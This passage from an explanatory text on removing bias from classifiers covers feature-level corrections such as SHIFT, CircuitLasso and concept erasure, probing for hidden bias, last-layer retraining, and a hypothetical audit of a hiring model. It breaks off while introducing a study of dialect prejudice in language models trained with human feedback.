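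Much of this is explained by the question the workers answered, which was whether a word cloud suggested abuse. A cloud with "these girls are terrible" plainly does, and the network also used that feature as evidence of abuse, so the feature was kept. But it probably responds to "girls" as well as to "terrible", and so makes the network more likely to label harmless tweets about girls as abusive. The votes removed 12 other features, and the retrained final layer had to rely more on those that remained. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the result unexpected. They did not measure the gaps after masking and before retraining, so it isn't clear which step caused the harm.

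The annotator with the stricter rule disabled 18 of the 30 features, and both gaps fell below their starting values. But the improvement over the original networks was only about as large as the variation between training runs, and the F1 score for the abusive category dropped from 0.68 to 0.61. This drop is a serious loss because some of the disabled features had detected real abuse of women.

The crowd did better when the shortcut had nothing to do with the task. One set of networks learned to tell Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups, partly by treating names such as Keith and Gregg as signs of atheism. The workers' votes disabled about 14 features. The F1 score then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where those names were no help. It is much harder to decide what to do with a feature that responds to both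 mentions of women and insults than with one that responds to an obviously irrelevant name.

### Splitting features into smaller ones

Mixed features are common in neural networks, and larger networks have more features to inspect. The language model BERT has 768 just before its final layer, which would make FIND's procedure very laborious. A sparse autoencoder helps separate mixed features but doesn't reduce the number to inspect. It is an additional network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of many narrower features, only a few of which are active at a time.

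Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model that describes each word with 512 numbers per layer. The autoencoder expresses these numbers, x, as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, and on average no more than about 200 are active. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of ε plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The second term penalises using many features at once, so the autoencoder tends to learn features that each account for something specific.

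The autoencoder isn't given a list of concepts to find, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature means. Machine-learning researchers rated how easy this was from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most for classifying biographies scored 81.5, while the model's own neurons (the individual numbers in its layers) scored 36.0. People outside the field might find the task harder.

### SHIFT: professors and nurses

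Marks and his colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT, which has four steps.

1. The program estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's correct answers. If m is the classifier's error and a is the feature's strength, switching the feature off changes the error by about −a × ∂m/∂a. For example, if the strength is 2 and the error falls by 0.3 for every unit of strength, the error will rise by about 0.6. The features with the largest effects make up the classifier's "circuit".
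2. A person inspects each feature in the circuit. The screen shows the passages that activate it most strongly and the words that become more or less likely when it is off.
3. The program sets the features that the person judged irrelevant to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, the program can retrain the final layer on the original data.

The researchers tested SHIFT on the worst case they could construct from Bias in Bios. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every label right from sex alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of these responded to words about women in women's biographies and made the words "husband" and "née" more likely. The features they kept included one that responded to "nurse"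 and "RN" (registered nurse).

In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's sex, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". The ideal is 50%. The worst group is the combination of sex and job, out of the four, that the classifier gets right least often.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
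| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Keywords only | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used, yet SHIFT nearly matched it after retraining. The first two columns come from the same answers, so they also show how accurate the classifier was for people who broke the pattern. It originally classified 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

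The researchers had wanted to inspect neurons in the same way but could interpret almost none of them, so they used the sex labels in the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons. Even with that advantage, removing neurons worked much less well. When they used the same labels to choose 55 autoencoder features, profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with the human choices, and accuracy for the worst group was 62.9%, lower than with the human choices. The inspectors, working without the sex labels, therefore chose features as well as a method that used them.

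The "keywords only" row shows a simpler kind of human correction. The researchers wrote down 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and the classifier's only inputs were scores for how closely each biography resembled each word.

### Larger models

Later work automated the inspection. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human inspector with a language model and uses the result to grade autoencoders:

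score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (oracle's accuracy − original accuracy)

By this formula, the human inspectors' removals in the table score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, includes a version of this test. It reports that both people and language models judged that the automatically chosen features fit the intended concept.

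*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) presented CircuitLasso, which needs less computation than SHIFT to find the features that a person should inspect. SHIFT has to calculate how the error responds to features throughout the model. CircuitLasso records the autoencoder features at one layer and trains a linear classifier on them, with a penalty on the total size of its weights. The penalty shrinks most weights to almost zero, and a person inspects the features with the largest weights. The researchers repeated the professor-and-nurse test on Pythia-70M and on two larger Google models, Gemma-2-2B (roughly 2 billion parameters) and Gemma-2-9B (roughly 9 billion).

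| | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Keywords only | 90.1% | 50.2% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
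| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 95.1% | 50.2% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

On Pythia-70M, switching off features had produced most of the improvement. In the Gemma models, it brought gender accuracy close to 50% but left the classifiers poor at recognising jobs. They had relied on gender as a shortcut, and without it they performed poorly until the final layer could give the remaining features more weight. A gender accuracy of 50% is therefore not enough to show that a correction has succeeded, since a classifier that guessed at random would achieve it too.

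The list of 20 keywords did nearly as well as the best methods on the larger model without anyone inspecting features, but someone must know in advance which words matter. SHIFT and CircuitLasso are more useful when nobody can write such a list, a situation that the task of telling professors from nurses does not test.

CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. Without retraining, it took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times leave out the human work, which was similar for both methods because CircuitLasso selected 59 features and SHIFT 71. They also leave out training the autoencoders. Marks and colleagues used about 2 billion words and word fragments to train theirs for a very small model, and they describe this step as the main obstacle to using larger models. Yin and colleagues avoided it by using autoencoders that others had published.

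People can also reduce the work by inspecting bigger components. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had suggested attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from different places in a text or picture. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports on this approach in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words and often labelled female doctors as nurses. Switching off a single head raised its accuracy on female doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%, so it still got nearly three quarters of them wrong. That head accounted for 87% of the reduction in bias that the researchers achieved by switching off all the heads they suspected.

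### Features that mix sex with occupation

Sparse autoencoders do not always separate concepts that occur together. Suppose that every biography in a set contains words about women, and half also contain words about nursing. Each concept adds one unit in its own direction, and the two directions are at right angles. Suppose also that the autoencoder has room for only one feature. If that feature represents women alone, the average squared error is 0.5. A feature that points about a third of the way from "women" towards "nursing" cuts the error to 0.19, so training will produce this mixed feature instead.

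*Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates this effect on artificial data. A stronger penalty on active features did not prevent it, but an autoencoder with enough features for all the concepts learned each one separately. Nobody knows how many features are enough for a real model.

An inspector who finds a feature for "woman who works as a nurse" faces the same choice as FIND's annotators. Keeping the feature preserves some of the bias, but removing it discards information about the job. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) try to avoid this choice in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLICE, is designed to find the smallest change to a model's internal numbers that removes their correlation with sex and leaves their correlation with occupation unchanged.

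SPLICE's protection of information about occupation helps mainly when the final layer stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that if someone retrains the layer without such a penalty, SPLICE gives exactly the same predictions as cruder methods that remove the same directions. This is because retraining can make up for any distortion of the remaining information, though it can't recover what was removed.

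### How much depends on the inspector?

In FIND's abuse detection experiment, the crowd increased gender bias and the single annotator reduced it, though both looked at the same word clouds. The crowd had to decide whether a feature was relevant to the task, and the annotator whether it involved gender. The annotator's question worked better against gender bias, but only someone who already suspects gender bias would ask it, and it would not have exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on names like Keith.

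Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance, but the people who inspected the 67 features had designed the experiment and knew that sex was the shortcut. A more convincing test would use inspectors who know only that the classifier is supposed to recognise professors and nurses. They would probably still judge words like "husband" irrelevant, but they might be less sure about a feature for caring for children, which could reflect a nurse's speciality or a woman's family life.

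An inspector also can't switch off what the autoencoder has missed. The part of x that no feature explains accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in Pythia-70M's internal numbers, and SHIFT puts it back unchanged. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, measured how much missing features matter by cutting the autoencoders to an eighth of their width. Gender accuracy after SHIFT was 54.0% with the full autoencoders and 68.2% with the narrower ones, which also left the worst group's accuracy at only 48.6%.

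The researchers then gave the cut autoencoders extra training on text similar to five sample biographies. Gender accuracy fell to 52.2%, and the worst group's accuracy rose to 78.8%. The same training raised the full-width version's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. In all these tests, they used labels from the balanced data to choose which features to remove, so the results show how much better features could help, but not how well a human inspector would use them.

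### Why retraining can bring a bias back

Retraining after features are removed uses the same data that made the classifier biased. In SHIFT's training set, sex still predicts the job perfectly. If any trace of sex survives in the remaining features, retraining can reduce error by giving that trace more weight, and nothing in the process favors the features that describe the work.

With the full autoencoders on Pythia-70M, this did not happen. Gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0% after retraining, presumably because the inspectors had found nearly all the features that carried information about sex. With the cut autoencoders of Muhamed and colleagues, it rose from 68.2% to 68.8%, so retraining did not reduce the bias. On Gemma-2-2B, gender accuracy rose by about one point after SHIFT and two after CircuitLasso, too little to matter much. The evidence so far suggests that retraining is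 safe if the inspectors removed the biased features thoroughly, but useless or harmful otherwise. Marks and colleagues retrained only the final layer. Retraining the whole language model could let it rebuild the features that the inspectors had switched off.

One approach is to keep unwanted features off throughout training. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025) describes a method that blocks chosen concepts while a language model learns a new task, so the model can't use them to lower its error. The method eliminated the spurious correlation in a gender-bias task. It succeeded in 10 of 16 cases on a second task, in which models saw two multiple-choice questions and had to learn which one to answer. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* presents the approach as an option for developers who can't change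 the training data. However, the method blocks only the concepts that somebody has found, and a model may carry the same information in a form that no inspector recognises.

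## How can one tell whether a bias was removed or only hidden?

A developer who claims to have removed a bias from a classifier may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The measure that guided the correction improved | Recalculate it for people who played no part in the correction |
| Other measures of fairness improved too | Calculate several, for each group and category separately |
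| The classifier stays fair in new conditions | Try it on data from another source, and retrain part of it on the original data |
| The model no longer contains the information behind the bias, or no longer uses it | Look for the information inside the model, then delete it and see whether the decisions change |

A bias is hidden if it no longer shows on the measure that guided the correction but still appears in another test. For example, Google's block on the word "gorilla" changed what the app displayed but not the classifier's scores.

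Recalculating the original measure catches only the most obvious failure, where a correction works on the reviewed cases and nowhere else. Other measures catch more, partly because averages can hide a bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose it correctly links a pronoun to "secretary" 60% of the time when the secretary is a woman and 20% of the time when the secretary is a man, and the reverse for "doctor". Its average accuracy is 40% for both sexes, even though it is more accurate in both jobs when the person fits the stereotype.

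Sun and colleagues describe gender-swapping, in which a tester changes "he" to "she" throughout a text and checks whether the model's answer changes. This test doesn't need correct labels, but it detects only reliance on the swapped words, so a classifier that favours men because of their hobbies would pass.

### Lipstick on a pig

The best-known evidence of hidden bias comes from word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, which a program learns from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that one popular embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured the gender bias of a word w as

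bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Here "he" and "she" stand for the vectors of those words, and all vectors have length 1. The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products. A positive total means the word leans towards "he", and a negative total means it leans towards "she".

Their correction removes the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction, g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

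They calculated g, which also has length 1, from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she". They did not change words like "mother" and "queen". For every other word, w′ · g is zero, so by this measure no bias remains.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for the bias elsewhere in the corrected vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity, without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words to predict which way each word had leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. They repeated the tests on GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that pushes gender into a single number in each word's vector during training so that users can drop it.

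| | Before removing the gender direction | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier that recovers the original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The bias survives because the correction hardly changes which words are close to each other. Four invented words, each represented by two numbers, show why. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction, and the second reflects the other words it appears near, such as "patient" and "appointment".

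| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.60, 0.80) | (0, 0.80) |
| receptionist | (−0.50, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| captain | (0.60, −0.80) | (0, −0.80) |
| boxer | (0.50, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) |

The correction sets the first number to zero, but the second still separates the jobs that leaned towards women from those that leaned towards men. "Nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain". In the real embedding, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had leaned towards men before the correction. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

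Gonen and Goldberg (2019) conclude that methods for debiasing word vectors are "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". They worry that a CV classifier using the corrected vectors could still learn to prefer one set of stereotyped words to another.

Some of what Gonen and Goldberg found reflects ordinary meaning. Before the correction, the words that leaned most towards women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most towards men included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful embedding has to separate clothing and motherhood from sport, so a program can sort many of these words by topic. Their test with first names is harder to explain by topic. After the correction, names like Amy and Lisa were still closer to words about family, and names like Paul and Steve to words about careers. Gonen and Goldberg did not build the CV classifier, so their experiments show that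 later models could use the remaining bias, but not how much harm it would do.

### Looking inside with a probe

The same kind of test works on a neural network. A tester trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's representation, which is the set of numbers inside the model that encode an input before the final decision. If the probe can tell men's CVs from women's using only these numbers, the representation contains information about sex.

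A probe's accuracy is a rough guide to how easy the information is to read, because a probe with enough training may succeed even when the information is hard to extract. Some researchers therefore report compression, which is higher when the information is easier to read. Writing down 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits. If the predictions a probe makes as it learns from more examples reduce this to 250 bits, the compression is 1,000/250, or 4.

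Using this measure, Mendelson and Belinkov found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) that a correction can improve a model's answers while making the bias inside it easier to detect. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn to answer yes if the second sentence only repeats words from the first, even though "the doctor thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the doctor".

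The corrections first train a deliberately weak model, which learns the shortcut, and then train the main model with less weight on the examples that the weak model handles easily. On sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, one of the best corrections raised accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0%. Yet the accuracy of a probe for whether the words overlapped also rose, from 88.8% to 93.0%, and its compression rose from 3.2 to 4.9.

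In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the models whose answers improved most tended to have the most readable bias. The correlations in those six ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, but each was based on only six to eight models. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26. Mendelson and Belinkov note that readable bias isn't necessarily bad. A model may need to recognise overlapping words to stop being misled by them. They studied shortcuts in language tests, not prejudice against people. Corrections for gender bias have made gender easier to read in some cases and harder in others.

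### Race in an image model

Sometimes a correction leaves in place almost all the information it was meant to remove. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SFID, a published method, on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with words. CLIP describes each photograph with 512 numbers. SFID finds the 100 that help most in guessing a person's race and replaces them with neutral values.

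Zhao and colleagues compared this with iterative nullspace projection, which removes whole directions. A direction is a weighted mixture of all 512 numbers, like the gender direction in word embeddings. They trained a classifier to predict race, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated the process on what was left. The table shows how often a probe was right after each correction for race.

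| | Race | Gender | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| SFID | 70.9% | 94.5% | 60.2% |
| Five directions removed | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| Ten directions removed | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Chance | 14.3% | 50% | 11.1% |

SFID replaced a fifth of the numbers but lowered the probe's accuracy by only half a point, because the other numbers carry much the same information. Removing ten directions brought the probe's accuracy close to chance but also destroyed much of the information about gender and age.

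SFID has another weakness on new data. Of the 100 numbers that best predicted gender in one collection of photographs, only 40 were among the top 100 in another. A team that chose its numbers from the first collection would miss most of the important ones in the second.

But the probe results are a poor guide to how the methods affected CLIP's answers. When CLIP chose among 52 occupations for people in photographs, the gap between two demographic groups was 11.60 on the researchers' scale. SFID reduced it to 10.15, and removing five directions reduced it to 9.94, a difference well within the margin of error. Both methods left more than 85% of the gap, so the far more thorough removal of information made almost no extra difference to CLIP's behaviour.

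### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model's decisions depend on it. This is the best argument against treating every successful probe as a sign of hidden bias. Some tasks also need the information. In French, "I am happy" is "je suis heureux" for a man and "je suis heureuse" for a woman. Sun and colleagues report that translations into French improved when researchers added the speaker's gender to each sentence. Erasing gender from a translation model would cause mistakes, many of them about women.

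A tester can find out whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words. Using BERT's last layer, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. After the researchers deleted this information by iterative nullspace projection, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so that layer contained the information but BERT wasn't using it there.

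Deleting the part of speech (noun, verb and so on), by contrast, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Any deletion damages a model to some extent, so the researchers added two controls. They removed an equal number of random directions, which left accuracy at 89.7%. They also gave the model back the correct part of speech after deleting it and retrained the final step, which fully restored accuracy. Across the six properties they tested, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT depended on it.

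The test is reliable only if the deletion removes little besides the targeted property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with a finer classification of parts of speech. Iterative nullspace projection needed 765 projections on a representation of 768 numbers, which left little information of any kind. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.9%, so the result can't show that BERT relied on parts of speech.

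A simpler method did much better. For two groups, mean projection takes the difference d between their average representations and removes it from every representation h:

h′ = h − [(h · d) / (d · d)] d

Both groups then have the same average. With more than two categories, the method removes one direction for each, 45 in this case. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%, so BERT did use the information. LEACE, a more elaborate method, gave similar results and comes with a proof that no linear probe (one that only adds up weighted numbers) can read the deleted information. Neither method guarantees anything against nonlinear probes, such as the classifier that recovered gender from Gonen and Goldberg's word vectors.

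*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts deletion with activation patching, which tests whether a piece of information is enough to produce a behaviour. A tester could copy the numbers that encode sex from a hiring classifier's processing of a man's CV into its processing of a rejected woman's CV. If the classifier then accepts her, those numbers were enough to change the decision.

### What the last layer can fix

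If a model's earlier layers have learned both the relevant features and the biased ones, reweighting those features in the last layer may be enough to make the model behave fairly.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that a network can learn what birds look like and still give too much weight to the background. One network was trained to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background always matched the bird. When it was tested on all four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy on the worst one was only 38.4%. On plain grey backgrounds, its accuracy was 94% even for the harder kind of bird.

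The researchers therefore kept every layer except the last and trained a new one in its place, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. The table shows the results on three tasks. The hair-colour network had learned to use sex as a shortcut because blond men made up only 1% of its training photographs.

| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
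|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These networks still contain whatever they learned about sex and backgrounds. That hardly matters if the aim is to classify blond men as accurately as everyone else. The method requires someone to know which groups to balance and to label a set of examples by group.

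Retraining only a model's last layer can also leave some of the shortcut in use. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training data had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the cancers did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. Accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, so more people with harmless lesions would get a false alarm.

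The new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Le and colleagues found that some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The corrected network also classified 98.6% of cancers correctly when the researchers added a patch to the image, compared with 85.8% without one, which suggests that patches still affected its answers.

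### How the last layer can bring a bias back

If a new last layer can make a model fairer, it can also undo the correction. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) used this to test for hidden bias. They corrected the biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset in one of three ways, then trained a language model to predict people's jobs from them. Subsampling drops biographies until each job has as many women as men, oversampling repeats some biographies to reach the same balance, and scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". After this training, they retrained only the model's last layer on the uncorrected data.

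One measure of bias was the correlation between the share of women in a job and how much better the classifier recognised women than men in that job. A correlation of zero would mean that this gap in recognition had no link with the stereotype.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation | Correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
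| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Most of the bias returned in the subsampled model when its last layer changed, even though subsampling had looked like by far the best correction. The probe result had already given reason for doubt, since gender was almost as easy to read as in the uncorrected model. Scrubbing made gender much harder to read, but the classifier still followed the stereotype nearly as closely as before. A team would therefore have chosen the scrubbed model if it relied only on a probe, or the subsampled model if it relied only on the correlation.

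The result also depends on the measure. Orgad and colleagues calculated a gap in sufficiency, which is the difference between men and women with the same predicted job in how likely they are to actually have it. Subsampling cut this gap from 9.45 to 1.22, and the improvement largely survived retraining, after which the gap was 1.32.

A fair objection to the retraining test is that retraining on biased data puts the bias back by design. In another experiment, the researchers left the language model untouched and trained only a last layer on subsampled data, and the correlation was just 0.15. A company that uses such a classifier unchanged gets the benefit, whatever the representation contains. The retraining test matters for a company that passes the model on or will later update it with its old records. Other developers often adapt a corrected model to a new task and may assume it is still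 fair.

### Why a clean probe result proves little

When a probe finds nothing, the information may be absent, or the test may have been too weak. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) gives a way to tell which. In a typical test, every text contains an explicit marker of the group, as in "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Hai and Li ran this test on six language models for gender, race, religion and age, and the probes scored a perfect 1.0 in all 24 cases. The score is the chance that the probe correctly ranks two texts, one from each group, so 0.5 is guessing.

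Real texts often contain no marker. Suppose that a share α of them do, and that a probe always recognises a marker. It then ranks a pair correctly if at least one of the two texts has a marker, and guesses if neither does. The best possible score is therefore

1 − (1 − α)² / 2

With α = 0.3, this is 1 − 0.49 / 2 = 0.755. Hai and Li measured scores between 0.67 and 0.73 on 300 texts, a little lower because real probes learn from limited data. The same models had given perfect scores before, and only the texts had changed.

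Their theory also gives the number of test texts that an ideal probe needs. For an 80% chance of detecting the information, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is about

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² / [3 × (best score − 0.5)²]

| Texts with a marker | Best possible score | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 870 |
| 2% | 0.520 | 5,300 |

If only 2% of texts have a marker, an auditor who tests 100 texts and finds no bias has learned almost nothing. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". More complex probes don't solve the problem. Under the theory's assumptions, no classifier can beat the limit, and the two nonlinear probes Hai and Li tried usually did worse than the linear one because they needed more data.

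Texts without a marker aren't always neutral, either. Hai and Li trained a probe on sentences with explicit words such as "man" and "woman", then applied it to sentences that mentioned only a job. The probe distinguished jobs held mostly by men from jobs held mostly by women with scores of 0.69 to 0.87. This resembles Gonen and Goldberg's finding about "nurse" and "receptionist". Counting explicit markers can therefore underestimate how much a text reveals. Hai and Li also caution that finding demographic information in a model is not evidence that the model harms anyone.

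### An audit of a hiring classifier

A hypothetical example shows how the tests can be used together. An employer's neural network accepts or rejects job applicants based on their CVs. Reviewers flagged women whose rejections they thought unfair, and the employer relabelled those records and retrained the network, aiming for a demographic parity ratio above 0.8. An auditor now tests the old and new versions on 1,000 other applicants. Independent assessors have judged which of these applicants are qualified, so the audit doesn't depend on the employer's labels.

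| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men accepted, out of 500 | 250 | 240 |
| Women accepted, out of 500 | 150 | 216 |
| Demographic parity ratio | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Qualified men accepted, out of 250 | 225 (90%) | 225 (90%) |
| Qualified women accepted, out of 250 | 140 (56%) | 180 (72%) |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Accepted men who are qualified | 90% | 94% |
| Accepted women who are qualified | 93% | 83% |

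The ratio used as the original measure rose from 0.60 to 0.90 on applicants the reviewers had never seen, so the employer's narrowest claim is true.

The equal opportunity difference has nearly halved, but the network still rejects 28% of qualified women, compared with 10% of qualified men. With 250 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The network has closed much of the gap in approval rates by accepting more unqualified women, 36 instead of 10. Accepted women are therefore now less likely than accepted men to be qualified, which a prejudiced manager might take as proof that the correction was a mistake.

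**New conditions.** On 1,000 applicants from another region, the ratio is 0.82, and chance could explain the drop from 0.90. The auditor then freezes every layer of the corrected network except the last, which she retrains on the employer's original file. The ratio falls to 0.63. As a check, she does the same to the uncorrected network, whose ratio stays at 0.60. Nine tenths of the improvement was therefore in the last layer, where a careless update could undo it.

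About one CV in ten contains something that reveals the applicant's sex, such as membership of a women's chess club. The employer's engineers had run a probe on the network using 100 CVs and got a score of 0.55. With so few CVs, scores vary by about 0.06 through chance, so the engineers had no basis for reporting that the network "does not encode gender". The auditor uses 1,000 CVs, which reduces the chance variation to about 0.02, and gets 0.58. The best possible score is 0.595, so the network contains nearly all the information about sex that the CVs offer.

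To find out whether the network uses information about sex, the auditor calculates the average difference between men's and women's representations on a separate set of CVs and removes that direction from the network's representations. The network then accepts 84% of qualified women, up from 72%, and 89% of qualified men, down from 90%. Removing random directions instead changes neither figure by more than one percentage point. The corrected network was therefore still rejecting some qualified women because of their sex.

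If the deletion had changed nothing, the auditor could have kept the information. Here the employer should keep the deletion and train a new last layer on a small set of reliably labelled CVs, with equal numbers of qualified and unqualified men and women. The remaining gap of five points may come from proxies that the deleted direction doesn't cover. The auditor will have to repeat the tests after the employer trains the new layer, and whenever it retrains on its old file.

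## Does human feedback remove prejudice from language models?

A language model such as GPT-4 writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories, so nobody can go through all its possible outputs and relabel the bad ones. Developers instead ask people to compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, then train the model to give answers like it more often. This human feedback is the same kind of correction as marking a loan decision unfair, on a larger scale. It has made models' descriptions of Black people more favourable, but there is little sign that it has reduced the prejudice that a person's dialect can trigger.

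### From comparisons to a score

People can't compare every answer a model might write, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the language model to increase

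average score − β × distance from the original model

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities of each word, and β sets its weight. This term keeps the model from drifting into nonsense that scores well. It also discourages changes to associations that don't affect the scores. If raters never compare answers about people who write in a dialect, a prejudice against those people can survive training intact.

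A reward model also gives each answer a single score, which hides raters' disagreements about what is offensive, much as a majority vote does.

### The same tweet in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues ran the best-known test of such a prejudice in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and translations of those tweets into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up".

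The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. An adjective's link with the dialect is the average of

log [P(adjective after African American English) / P(adjective after standard English)]

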